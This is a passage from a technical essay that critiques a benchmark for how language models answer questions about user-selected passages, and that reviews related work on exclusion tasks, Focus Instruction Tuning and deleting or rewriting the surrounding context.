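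They also tried contexts written entirely by models, but these were logically simple and too similar. Training on them improved models little, although the paper gives no figures for this. The conversations from Zhang and colleagues are of this kind. Simple chats may be enough to teach a model what a selection is, but they probably give it little practice with the long, untidy documents that people highlight.

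To measure how much familiar facts help, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made ten versions of each, replacing the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones. The replacements follow rules so that the text still makes sense. For example, if an article reports nine injured and five dead, for a total of fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up.

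All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced facts. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. But the models' wrong answers on the invented versions were rarely the ones that would have been right for the real article. The models weren't just repeating memorized facts, so familiar content apparently makes the reading and reasoning easier in some other way. This suggests that a model's score on selections about real things somewhat overstates how well it reads the selected text.

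### Errors that the checks miss

The paper's multiple-choice example with several selected passages contains a clear mistake. The chat describes what serotonin and dopamine do, and the user asks for the effects, risks and benefits of "the neurotransmitter discussed" in the selection. The reference answer rejects option A, on dopamine, because A mentions schizophrenia and addiction and the selected passages don't. It then accepts option C as a complete match and says that C doesn't mention those conditions, although C does mention them in its last few words.

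The item has other problems. According to the reference answer, one selected passage is about dopamine and the other only about serotonin, so it isn't clear which neurotransmitter the question is about. Option C also includes the claim that doctors prescribe drugs acting on dopamine receptors, which isn't in either passage as described. If these descriptions are right, the fourth option, that the selection is insufficient, looks better than C.

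The example with the instrument prices has a smaller error. Its fourth option is that more than one option is correct or that all are wrong, but the reference answer describes it as a claim that the selection is irrelevant. Two of the paper's five multiple-choice examples therefore include a false statement about their own options. Five examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but this isn't a good sign.

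The neurotransmitter item could have passed because the checks record which option the model picks, and a model that has to choose may pick C as the closest match even if the selected passages don't support all of it. A text search for "schizophrenia" would have found the problem, because the word is in option C and, according to the reference answer, in neither selected passage.

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the whole reference answer, which in the multiple-choice items is mostly analysis, followed by the chosen letter. This item therefore trains the model to write that an option doesn't mention something when it does, and to apply the rule against unselected facts to one option but not another. Scattered mistakes like this probably do little harm among thousands of better items. A consistent pattern would be worse, for example if the generating model knew which option was supposed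 to be chosen and tended to write an analysis that justified it.

Training can tolerate a fair amount of error. Wu and colleagues accept reference answers that miss up to 40% of their own criteria, and they keep the generating model's original reasoning because cleaned-up versions worked less well. Their model improved from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench. But those answers could draw on a whole document, so errors about which passage a fact came from didn't matter much.

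A bigger concern is that the generating model checks its own items. The best evidence I know of comes from a different setting, questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models'. After adjustment for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own.

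The sufficiency check has a model solve the question again rather than approve an existing answer. When Jin and colleagues tried this with the earlier answer hidden, the model repeated its original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. They got better results by reducing the answer to one specific, observable difference from a rival answer and testing only that. For the neurotransmitter item, such a test might check whether either selected passage mentions addiction.

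Another option is to have a second model check the items. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) bounds how much this can help. If one model misses 20% of bad items and another misses 30%, the share that both miss is at most 20%, and at least 6% unless their errors are negatively correlated. When two models judged the same claims, their errors were correlated. Using models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't remove the shared blind spot. Zhang and colleagues already use generators from two companies, so having one check the other's items would be an inexpensive improvement, though it wouldn't replace human review.

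Tighidet and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in the *Mind the Quote* pipeline, to draft questions and answers for 100 articles. Fifteen people then checked the drafts and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs. The whole annotation process, including marking names and writing replacement rules, took about 200 hours. A similar review of the 23,000 training items might find errors in fewer than half of them, because some of the changes were refinements and the drafts had not been filtered beforehand. But nobody reviewed the training items by hand, and I expect they contain a substantial number of errors.

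### Human checks on the benchmark

The paper is inconsistent about how much of the benchmark people checked. The introduction says that human annotators validated every item. The description of the fifth stage says that a model rates how well each item fits its intended topic, tone and task, and that people inspect only the items rated below a threshold. If the second account is right, an item with a wrong answer could score well and never be seen by a person.

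To test the benchmark as a whole, Zhang and colleagues made a smaller reference version by filtering and correcting some of the items by hand. They ran ten models on both versions. The correlation between the scores averaged 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.88 for written answers, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across individual tasks.

The correlations don't really support the paper's conclusion that the benchmark is suitable for evaluating real-world quotation. The reference items are edited versions of the generated ones, so both sets have the same invented users asking the same kinds of questions. The test does show that correcting the items by hand leaves the models in roughly the same order, but even that is uncertain with ten models. The 95% confidence interval for the single-passage correlation of 0.83 runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.96. A correlation also can't reveal errors that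 affect every model equally, since the correlation would still be 1 if the corrections raised every score by 20 points.

A further weakness is that GPT-4o-mini scores the written answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the reference answers. On 25 items per task, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scoring is generally unbiased, but correlation can't rule out a consistent bias, since a judge that always scored one point higher than humans would have a correlation of 1.

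The judge gets only the two answers, without the conversation or the selection, so its score can't reflect whether an extra fact came from the selected passage or from somewhere else. If a reference answer contains an unselected fact, as option C does in the neurotransmitter item, a model that correctly leaves the fact out may get a lower score than one that includes it.

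## Exclusion tasks, in which the marked text must be left out

In exclusion tasks, the model must leave out the text that the user marks, whereas in the other four tasks that Zhang and colleagues define, it works from the marked text. Exclusion tasks account for 4,800 of the 23,000 training items.

The requests follow nine task types. In two nearly identical types, the model summarises whatever the user hasn't marked. In others it outlines the remaining text, extracts keywords from it, lists the people and organisations mentioned in it, or ranks or compares its figures. The last two types concern private information. In one, the answer must not reveal the marked data, and in the other the model removes or masks details such as names and addresses while keeping the rest. Simple redaction hardly needs a language model, since a program that has the token positions can delete the marked words.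 A model is more useful when a name also appears somewhere the user didn't mark, or when a sentence needs rewording around the gap.

In the healthcare example, the reply raises concerns about diagnostic errors, patient privacy and human oversight, and the user marks the privacy passage (tokens 80 to 115). The reference answer lists the other two concerns. A model that overlooked the mark would list all three, and one that treated it as an ordinary selection would list only privacy.

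The paper's multiple-choice example is less natural. A reply links serotonin in the hippocampus to memory, dopamine in the prefrontal cortex to decision-making, and norepinephrine in the amygdala to emotion. The user asks which neurotransmitter and brain region matter for "the specified cognitive function", ignoring the selected parts, but never specifies a function. The question has a single answer only if two of the three passages are marked. The reference analysis favours dopamine, so the other two are presumably marked. Excluding them is then equivalent to selecting the dopamine passage. A model that mistakenly answers from the marked passages has two wrong options to choose from.

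### One mark with two meanings

A model trained only on tasks in which the marked text is useful could do well by always drawing on that text, without checking whether the request said to use it or ignore it. Even without such training, making the marked text more prominent can lead a model to use it when it should be ignored. When Zhang and colleagues placed a copy of the marked text before the request, a Qwen2.5-3B model without such training got 15.2% of the exclusion questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing.

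Training only on exclusion items would teach the model to always leave out the marked text. The model has to see both kinds of item to learn to tell from the request whether to use the marked text or leave it out. Always using the marked text would be appropriate on about 79% of the items in this training set, so nearly all the training pressure to check the request comes from the exclusion items.

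A model should need the request to determine whether to use the marked text or leave it out, but in this data it could partly infer this from the conversation's subject. Each task has its own list of request types, and the pipeline seems to write each conversation for a single task, so a chat full of addresses and ID numbers is more likely to belong to an exclusion item. A cleaner design would pair the same conversation and selection with two requests, one to use the marked text and one to leave it out.

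*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts with opposite instructions, although its models choose between the whole context and what they learned in training. One prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. The right answer is London if the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and Paris if it is "Ignore the context". A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both answers right, so a model that always follows the context would get half the questions right but none of the pairs. After fine-tuning, models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families scored between 85% and 95%.

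With Zhang and colleagues' trained adapter, the Qwen model answered 92.8% of the exclusion questions correctly and did about as well on ordinary selections, so it must usually recognize which kind of task it has. But they score each exclusion item separately. Scoring pairs of items that differ only in the request would show whether the model can switch between the two tasks.

### Not mentioning a passage and not being influenced by it

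Keeping a passage out of the answer is easier to check than keeping it from influencing the answer. In the notation used earlier, a passage has no influence if, for every possible answer $y$,

$$P_\theta(y \mid H, \mathcal{R}, U) = P_\theta(y \mid H_{-\mathcal{R}}, U')$$

where $H_{-\mathcal{R}}$ is the conversation with the marked passages deleted and $U'$ is the request without the instruction to ignore them. The right-hand side is the blinded baseline.

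A passage can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in it. For example, the price list for laboratory instruments includes an EEG system at $20,000. Suppose the user marks that price and asks for the average of the others. The other five prices average $1,160, while all six average $4,300. A model that answers "$4,300" has clearly used the marked price, even though it didn't mention the EEG system.

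If the user asked for a ranking instead, this error couldn't show, because the other five instruments come in the same order whether or not the model takes the EEG system into account. The nine task types include ranking and comparing figures but not calculating totals or averages, which would be a simple way to test whether the excluded text influences the answer.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the healthcare reply had added, in the part about human oversight, that doctors help keep records confidential. A model that had never seen the privacy passage might still list confidentiality, because the unmarked text mentions it. That seems fine in a summary of the remaining text, but it would be a serious failure if the model repeated a phone number that appears twice and that the user marked only once. When the goal is to hide private data, the test should therefore be whether the data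 appears in the output, not whether the output matches the blinded baseline.

The exclusion items mostly test whether the answer mentions the excluded text. Because GPT-4o-mini scores written answers against the reference answer, a list that includes privacy should lose marks. But if reading about data breaches led the model to put more emphasis on human oversight, the score would probably be the same. A multiple-choice question can reveal the excluded text's influence only if it changes which option the model picks.

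Christian and Mazor avoided this limit by measuring the odds of "yes" against "no". GPT-4.1's odds differed from its blinded odds by a factor of about 47 on average, and telling it to ignore race and gender raised the factor to about 104. Each answer was a single word, so it couldn't mention either attribute.

Zhang and colleagues present an attention map for an exclusion item, in which the model gives the marked passage less weight when answering after training. But later tokens may already carry information from the passage, so lower attention doesn't establish that the passage has no influence. A better test would be to delete the marked text from each benchmark item, run the model again and compare the probabilities of the options with and without it. The data already include the positions of the marked text, so this test would take little work, at least for items whose remaining text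 makes sense alone.

### Focus Instruction Tuning

The closest training method for "focus on this, ignore that" is Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), from *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, ICML 2025). FIT trains a model to base its answer on one feature of the input, such as the genre of a text or the gender of a person in it, and to disregard another. Each task has a core feature, which fully determines the right label, and one or more spurious features, which may correlate with certain labels in some data but don't determine them.

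In Lamb and colleagues' main experiment, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). This relationship is the core feature, and the genre of the source is the spurious feature. The researchers arbitrarily assign entailment to travel writing, neutral to fiction, and contradiction to government documents.

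In training, 95% of examples come with a focus instruction, which names a feature to focus on, a feature to ignore, or one of each. The different kinds of instruction are equally common. The researchers worded them in many ways, such as "Do not let [the feature] play any role in your assessment". The other 5% of examples have no focus instruction, so that the model also learns the ordinary task.

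The instruction determines the target answer, which the paper calls the focus label. If $y$ is the true label and $y_s$ is the label assigned to the spurious feature's value $s$, then

$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the instruction is empty, focuses on the core feature, or only ignores the spurious one} \\ y_s & \text{if the instruction focuses on the spurious feature} \end{cases}$$

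In an invented example, the first sentence, from a travel guide, is "The museum is open every day", and the second is "The museum closes on Mondays." The second contradicts the first, but the label for travel writing is entailment.

| Focus instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| None | Contradiction |
| Focus on the relationship | Contradiction |
| Ignore the genre | Contradiction |
| Focus on the relationship and ignore the genre | Contradiction |
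| Focus on the genre | Entailment |
| Focus on the genre and ignore the relationship | Entailment |

Training then minimises the usual fine-tuning loss, with the focus label as the answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{focus}} \mid I, I_{\text{focus}}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the sentence pair, $I$ is the ordinary task instruction and $I_{\text{focus}}$ is the focus instruction. The same sentence pair can have different right answers depending on the instruction, as in the pairs about the capital of France.

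### Why the genre must not predict the true label

In the training data, a pair of sentences from travel writing is equally likely to be entailment, neutral or contradiction. Lamb and colleagues arrange this by first picking a genre at random. With probability $\rho$ they then draw a pair whose true label matches the genre's assigned label, and otherwise they choose one of the other two labels at random. Setting $\rho$ to 1/3 gives each of the other labels a probability of

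$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so the genre carries no information about the true label. With $N$ labels, $\rho$ would be $1/N$.

If $\rho$ were 0.9, the two labels would agree in nine items out of ten. A model told to ignore the genre could answer from it anyway and be right 90% of the time, and a model told to focus on the genre could get the same score by using the relationship between the sentences. Only one item in ten would show whether the model was following the instruction. When $\rho$ is 1/3, the labels differ in two-thirds of the items, and using the wrong feature is no better than guessing.

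In exclusion items, a model shouldn't be able to tell from a passage's content whether the user has marked it. The healthcare example marks the privacy passage, and two of the nine task types are about hiding private data. If private details are marked more often than other text, a model can learn to leave them out regardless of what the user marks. Using the same reply several times, with a different concern marked each time, would fix this. The pipeline allows for this because it writes one request to fit several selections, but the paper doesn't report how evenly the marks are distributed.

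### Results on genres and stereotypes

Lamb and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B. They compared FIT with ordinary training on the true labels and with training on the same inputs and focus labels but without the focus instructions. In three of the four main test sets, the genre's label matched the true label in one third, 90% and 10% of the items, respectively. In the fourth, the labels again matched in 90% of the items, but the researchers had reassigned the labels among the genres. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across the four sets.

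| Model | Instruction at test time | Trained on true labels | Trained on focus labels without instructions | FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ignore the genre | 88.5 | 72.6 | 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Focus on the genre | 33.4 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ignore the genre | 87.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Focus on the genre | 35.2 | 55.2 | 92.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | Ignore the genre | 89.1 | 58.5 | 78.1 |
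| Vicuna-13B | Focus on the genre | 33.7 | 50.2 | 89.4 |

FIT easily outperforms training on focus labels without instructions. That baseline is a fair control for the data, but its task is impossible to learn because identical inputs have different targets and the prompt contains nothing to distinguish them.

When told to ignore the genre, the models trained on true labels score as high as FIT or higher, by 11 points for Vicuna. Their training didn't reward using the genre, so they ignore it regardless of the instruction. A high score on "ignore" therefore doesn't show that a model is following the instruction. A high score on "focus on the genre" does, because the other models fail there.

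The four test sets also roughly test whether the genre still influences the FIT models when they are told to ignore it. If it affected many of their answers, their accuracy should rise when the genre points to the right answer and fall when it doesn't. The standard deviation of their accuracy across the sets was only about one percentage point, compared with 6 to 11 points for the models trained on focus labels without instructions. This test can miss influence too weak to change a label. The untrained models' accuracy was also nearly as steady, presumably because they had no reason to connect travel writing with entailment, so the experiment mostly shows that models can ignore an association they learned in the same training.

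BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, is a more realistic test, since models can pick up stereotypes before any fine-tuning. One question describes an engineering interview involving a man and a woman, and the model has to say who posed a technical question. The core feature is the information in the text, and the spurious answer is the one a stereotype would suggest. Lamb and colleagues trained on six types of bias and also tested on three others. On the unseen types, FIT models got 97% to 98% right when told to ignore the bias, and gave the stereotyped answer 83% to 85% of the time when told to focus on it. Models trained on true labels were at least as good at ignoring the bias, at 98% to 99%, but gave the stereotyped answer only about a quarter of the time when told to focus on it.

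The models could also ignore three genres that were absent from training, and FIT's accuracy on these stayed above 80%. They couldn't focus on the new genres, because they had not learned which labels went with them. Rewording the focus instructions made almost no difference. In a version of BBQ without answer options, the models wrote their own short answers, and FIT still outperformed the baselines.

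To check whether FIT had damaged the models' general abilities, GPT-4o rated their answers to 500 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. Llama's average went from 3.51 to 3.45, Mistral's stayed at 3.65 and Vicuna's went from 3.46 to 3.50, with no statistically significant changes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 29.4% to 29.0%. The paper concludes that FIT doesn't hurt performance. The ratings are better evidence for this than the MMLU results, because guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%, so scores on the test as the researchers ran it had little room to fall.

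### Looking beyond the output

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, object that FIT measures control only by the model's outputs. They work with models that also process images or sound, and add small trainable modules for different kinds of evidence, such as a film's plot and the look of its poster. The instruction sets how much each group of modules contributes, through a gate between 0 and 1. They measure reliance on a group by how fast the log probability of the target answer changes as the group's gate moves, averaging the absolute value over the test items.

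When the model was told to focus on the core evidence, this sensitivity was 0.184 for the core modules and 0.071 for the spurious ones. When it was told to ignore the core evidence, the figures were 0.069 and 0.153. The instruction substantially changes which evidence the model relies on, but the evidence it should ignore still has some influence.

Even a sensitivity of zero wouldn't prove that the evidence had no influence, because the gates control only the added modules and the original model still processes the whole input. Chung and colleagues also ran a test closer to a blinded baseline, in which they removed spurious features and checked whether the predictions changed. FiLoRA's predictions were more stable than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The same group's later *GUIDE* (2026) also evaluates the output, using human ratings of whether image captions follow the requested emphasis.

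### What does not carry over to marked passages

FIT's instructions name a feature in words, and the model has to recognise it in the text. The instructions don't give token positions, so the method doesn't train a model to find the boundaries of a marked passage or to tell two similar sentences apart. A model's success at ignoring gender throughout a text is therefore weak evidence that it could ignore the second paragraph and still use the third.

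The focus-label rule is also hard to apply to passages, because it needs a known label for every value of the spurious feature, and the passage on patient privacy has none. For an exclusion item, someone instead has to write and check an answer based on the remaining text. The natural counterpart to "focus on the genre" is an ordinary selection item with the same passage marked.

The main experiments also don't test whether a model can keep content out of a longer answer, because the models could generate at most five new tokens, enough for a label such as "contradiction". A model trained this way might be good at keeping gender from affecting a decision but still include the privacy concern in a written list.

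Overlap may be the hardest problem. Lamb and colleagues ran another experiment with three shortcuts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, such as checking whether all the words of the second appear in the first. FIT worked on the two shortcuts used in training but was less accurate on the third, probably because the shortcuts overlap, according to the paper. For example, "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" followed by "The actor slept" fits all three. Passages in a conversation also often overlap, because people return to a point or restate it. An instruction to ignore one passage doesn't specify what to do when its content appears elsewhere.

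## Combination tasks, in which the selected text needs its surroundings

The simplest way to make a model answer only from selected passages is to delete the rest of the context before sending the request. Deletion needs no special training, and it guarantees that the deleted text can't leak into the answer, which training can't guarantee. For a self-contained passage, such as the reply about Altruria, this method is hard to improve on.

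The guarantee doesn't cover information from the model's training. A model given only the passage on the Federal Reserve could still add the 2% inflation target. The bigger problem is that selected words often depend on the text around them. Some passages are hard to follow without that text, but in combination and pronoun tasks, most or all of the answer is outside the selection.

### What a passage loses on its own

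Slobodkin and colleagues used their news highlights to measure how surrounding text affects fluency. For each of 100 articles, they compared the highlights pasted together, the output of a model given only the highlights, and the output of a model given the whole article with the highlights marked. Crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5, where 3 meant only somewhat coherent. The pasted highlights averaged 2.76, the highlights-only model 3.12 and the whole-article model 4.58. The low scores without the rest of the article fit the researchers' finding that 74% of the document-summary pairs needed some surrounding text.

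The surrounding text explains only part of the gap between the two models. The highlights-only model trained on the DUC articles alone, while the other also trained on the much larger CNN and Daily Mail collection, because each did best that way. Many of the highlights are also sentence fragments, so a user who marks a whole paragraph would probably lose less when the model ignores the surrounding text.

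Each model made a different kind of error on one of the paper's examples, an article about the Booker Prize shortlist. The highlights include a remark that some of the writers are "B-team writers at best". The highlights-only model couldn't leak the rest of the article, which had been deleted, but it added that others are "non-fiction writers at worst" and cited a Wall Street Journal editorial, both of which it made up. The model with the whole article invented nothing of this kind, but it described two of the shortlisted novels, which weren't in the highlights.

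The highlights-only model's output shared more words with the highlights, scoring 79.37 on ROUGE-1 against 70.15 for the other model. But ROUGE-1 doesn't distinguish harmless connecting words from added facts, and the researchers didn't count facts for the highlights-only model, so it is unclear which model added more unsupported material overall.

Whole sentences often depend on the surrounding text too. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators to rewrite sentences from Wikipedia so that they made sense alone. About 30% of the sentences needed no changes. Over 60% needed edits, such as replacing "she" with a name or adding the event that a sentence was about, and the annotators couldn't fix the remaining 10% or so with small edits. In a pilot study, news and literary text was substantially harder to rewrite this way.

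Deletion does less harm when the request is specific enough. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the assistant's earlier replies from conversations and kept the user's messages. On follow-up requests, answers written without those replies still had win rates of about 40% for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many of the follow-ups contained concrete instructions or depended only on something the user had said.

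### When the selection sets the comparison

In combination tasks, deleting the unselected text removes the information that the user is asking for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a price list with six laboratory instruments: an EEG system at $20,000, a PET scan at $3,000, an fMRI session at $1,200, an eye tracker at $800, equipment for measuring skin conductance at $500 and a heart rate monitor at $300. The user selects the last two and asks which instruments cost more. The model needs the selected prices for the comparison, but the four instruments that cost more are all in the unselected text.

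| Option | Instruments that cost more | How a model could arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| A | PET scan | By treating the EEG system and the fMRI session as the selection |
| B (correct) | EEG system, PET scan, fMRI session, eye tracker | By comparing the selected prices with the others |
| C | None | By reading only the two selected prices |

The wrong options are useful because they correspond to different mistakes. Option C is the decoy for the automatic context check, and option A detects when a model reads the whole list but starts from the wrong instruments.

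"Cost more than the ones I selected" could mean more than at least one of them or more than all of them. Both readings give the same answer here because the user selected the two cheapest instruments. If the selection were the EEG system and the fMRI session, as in option A, the PET scan would cost more than one of them, but nothing would cost more than both. Anyone writing one question for several selections would need to check that each selection leaves only one reasonable answer.

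The item comparing minimum drug sentences in Jurisdictions A, B and C is easier, because the unselected replies already state that B is more lenient than A and that C is stricter than both. The model still has to recognise that the user selected A, but it can copy the comparisons instead of making them.

Both items tell the model, in the same sentence, to use only "the selected quotations and the related information". That is fair, since the model needs to know it may go beyond the selection. But a real user would probably mark a price and type "what's more expensive?" without that instruction. If most of the training items include the sentence, a model could learn to rely on it and keep too strictly to the selection when it is missing. Two printed items are too few to show how common the wording is.

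The pipeline has 16 types of combination task. In six, the model compares figures, dates or other attributes. In five, it gives the reason for a selected statement when that reason is in the unselected text. For example, the selected statement is "Then you should rest early", and the unselected reason is "I am very tired from work today".

In another type of combination task, the unselected text contradicts the selected text. For example, the selected sentence gives a meeting time of 3 PM, but the unselected text reports a delay until 4 PM. The model should answer 4 PM if the user wants to know when to turn up, but 3 PM if the user wants to know what the selected message said, so the request has to make the purpose clear.

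### When the selection is a single pronoun

Pronoun items depend even more on the surrounding text, because the selected word has almost no content of its own. The CoNLL-2012 annotations identify who "he" is, so the generating model writes only the question and the rest of the answer.

One item uses a news report about peace talks between Israel and the Palestinians. The user selects a single token, apparently the "He" in "He also acknowledged the Palestinian refugees' right of return", and asks what the person it refers to advocates. The right answer identifies him as Hosni Mubarak, then Egypt's president, and lists his positions: Israel's leaders should stop talking about war, make peace with the Palestinians and Syria, and return the land captured in 1967. It also mentions the refugees' right of return.

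Three sentences in the report begin with "He", and each "He" refers to a different man. The other two men are Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, and Barak's security adviser. As with "it" in the economic report, the model needs the selected word's position to identify the man. Every fact in the answer comes from the unselected text, and deleting that text would leave the model with only the word "He".

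The scoring instructions for written answers separate finding the right person from describing what that person did. An answer that names the wrong person gets 2 out of 5, and one that lists several people including the right one gets 3. An answer that names only the right person gets 5 if it describes the person's actions or views accurately and 4 if it doesn't. This scale is more informative than marking answers right or wrong, because a low score suggests that the model had trouble locating the pronoun, while a 4 suggests that it had trouble reading the report.

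### Interpretation and evidence

Even when the user asks for an answer "only" from the selection, the model may need unselected text to understand it. It is hard to decide when the model has stopped interpreting the selection and started adding to it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem, how to judge whether a source supports a chatbot's answer. It makes a useful distinction between the conversation, which helps a reader interpret the answer, and the source, which must support the answer by itself. In the main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers, "he was 25 years old". The conversation establishes who "he" is and which album the answer is about, and the source supports the claim by giving Harrison's date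 of birth and the album's release date. The test is whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released."

Here the conversation helps to interpret the answer, but a selected passage may itself need interpreting too. Annotators using Rashkin and colleagues' method could set aside an item if its source was too short or had unclear references, but a chat assistant can't refuse every such selection. Choi and colleagues fill this gap by defining a valid rewrite as a sentence that makes sense without context and has the same truth conditions as the original sentence in its context.

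Combining the two ideas gives a workable rule. The model may use unselected text to work out what the selection means, including who or what it refers to and which time or place it is about. Every claim in the answer must then follow from the selection, read in that way. If $S$ is the selection, $c$ is the unselected context and $S_c$ is a stand-alone version of $S$ with the same meaning, a claim $a$ may appear in the answer only if

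$$S_c \models a$$

that is, only if $S_c$ supports $a$ without further help from $c$. In a combination task, the user lifts this restriction for the related text.

The 1998 economic report is a fairly easy case. Suppose the user selects the clause about the economy staying in negative growth "if it didn't adopt good economic policies" and asks for the forecast. Under the rule, the model can answer that Japan's economy will keep shrinking in 1998 unless the country adopts good policies. "Japan" and "1998" come from unselected text, but they only identify what the clause is about. The estimate in the next sentence, growth of about minus 0.5%, is a separate fact, so the model must leave it out even though many users would find it helpful.

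Choi and colleagues' data includes a harder case. A Wikipedia article explains that melting ice takes about 80 times as much energy as warming the same mass of water by one degree Celsius. According to the next sentence, the ratios for metals are "even greater", typically between 400 and 1,200. Suppose the user selects the second sentence and asks what it means.

The model has to explain what the ratio is, because otherwise the numbers are meaningless. It may also mention that the ratios are higher than the one for ice, since "even greater" refers to that comparison. It should leave out the figure of 80, because the sentence's meaning doesn't depend on the exact value for ice. But careful annotators might well disagree, since "even greater" could reasonably be read as "greater than 80". Choi and colleagues give this sentence as an example that small edits can't make self-contained. A benchmark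 could accept answers with or without such a detail and penalize only clear additions like the growth estimate.

### Rewriting the selection before deleting the rest

The rule suggests a compromise between deleting the unselected text and sending everything. One model could read the whole text and rewrite the selection so that it stands alone, and a second model could answer from the rewritten version.

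In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) tested the rewriting step on articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They selected sentences that linked to sources and had language models rewrite them with the full article available. When models used the sentences to judge whether claims were true or false, the rewrites raised macro-F1, the average F1 score across the two labels, by 4 to 7 points for all six models tested.

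Rewriting also made the sentences easier to find. The researchers searched sentences from all the articles for evidence about a given claim and scored each search as one divided by the rank of the first relevant result. The average score rose from 0.43 for the original sentences to between 0.46 and 0.59 for the rewritten ones, depending on the rewriting model. The experiment doesn't include a model that reads the whole article, so it doesn't show how much of the lost context rewriting recovers.

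Rewriting can also reintroduce leakage. In one of the paper's examples, "He took office in 2019" becomes a sentence saying that Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019. The name and the office explain the original sentence, but the month is a new fact. Under the rule above, a model answering only from the selection shouldn't have it.

The paper's automatic check wouldn't catch a fact added from outside the selection. It estimates whether the rewritten sentence implies the original, and a sentence with an added fact can still do that. Two annotators also read 100 of the rewritten sentences, and the researchers report no factual inconsistencies in the sample, but this doesn't rule out accurate facts from outside the selection.

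The rewriting prompt in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) allows only clarifications that are clearly attributable to the sentence and its context. That should discourage invention, but it would still allow the month if the month appeared nearby. The prompt also calls for the fullest possible clarification, whereas a selection needs the smallest one that makes it understandable. A better check would test whether the original would be unclear without each added word, which would allow "Zelenskyy" but not "May".

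### Systems that pass on only selected text

Document assistants that select whole sources, such as Gemini Notebook, avoid much of this problem because a pronoun is usually in the same document as the name it refers to. Selecting passages within a document is riskier because the selection may include the pronoun but leave out the name.

*Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) describes a system in which one model highlights passages in the retrieved documents and a second model writes the answer from those passages alone. The second model never receives the user's question, because the system is mainly meant to stop hostile users from giving that model instructions.

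Even so, the answers were about as accurate as those of an ordinary system that gives one model both the documents and the question. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, a language model judged 95% of answers correct for the best-scoring version of the highlighter and 94% for the ordinary system. On biomedical questions, the figures were 89% and 86%.

This is encouraging for deletion, but users select text differently. The highlighter in this version drafts an answer before choosing the passages, so it can include the surrounding text the answer needs. A user who highlights a paragraph in a chat may not notice that it starts with "This" or depends on a definition two replies earlier.

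Cherubin and Paverd also expect the design to fail when a user asks for the total of annual leave and national holidays, because the question is hidden from the second model, which has no other indication that the user wants a sum. A chat assistant that sent the selection together with the request wouldn't have this problem. The system was also slow, taking 8.66 seconds per question compared with 0.78.

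About 10% of the RepliQA questions have no answer in the document. The most accurate version declined to answer only about 1% of these, compared with 24% for the ordinary system. Another version of the highlighter declined 40%, so the two-model design doesn't make this failure inevitable.

Deletion can help more when the conversation is long and mostly irrelevant. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 to choose which of four replies to a request best suited the user. The conversation histories averaged about 157,000 characters. When the models received only the snippet that revealed the relevant preference, about 1,800 characters on average, each model's accuracy rose by 15.6 percentage points, from 43.3% to 58.9% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 54.4% to 70.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Current models evidently still do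 worse when given a lot of irrelevant text.

Those snippets came from the benchmark's own annotations. A program that chose sentences by their similarity to the request, keeping about 5% of the history, found at least one relevant sentence for only 61% of the questions. Accuracy with these sentences was about the same as with the full history.

In 30 of the 180 questions, the user had later asked the assistant to forget a preference. On these, the models did worse with a shortened history than with the full one, by 16.7 points when the program chose the sentences and by 33.3 points when a model summarised the history. These gaps amount to only 5 and 10 questions. The likely cause is that a shortened history can keep the preference but omit the request to forget it.

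A user's own selection can cause the same problem. Suppose someone selects a price from early in a chat, and a later message corrects it. Under the rule above, the answer should still give the selected price, because the correction is separate evidence. A model that can read the whole chat could add that a later message gives a different price, but a model that received only the selection could not.

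## Selections that do not contain the answer

A user may also select a passage that doesn't contain the answer to their question. Suppose someone selects the reply on Hobbes and asks why Altruria introduced a basic income. The answer is in the next reply, which they didn't select. Or suppose they select the passage on the Federal Reserve and ask for its inflation target, which the model could know only from training. If the user wants an answer from the selection alone, the model should say in both cases that the answer isn't there.

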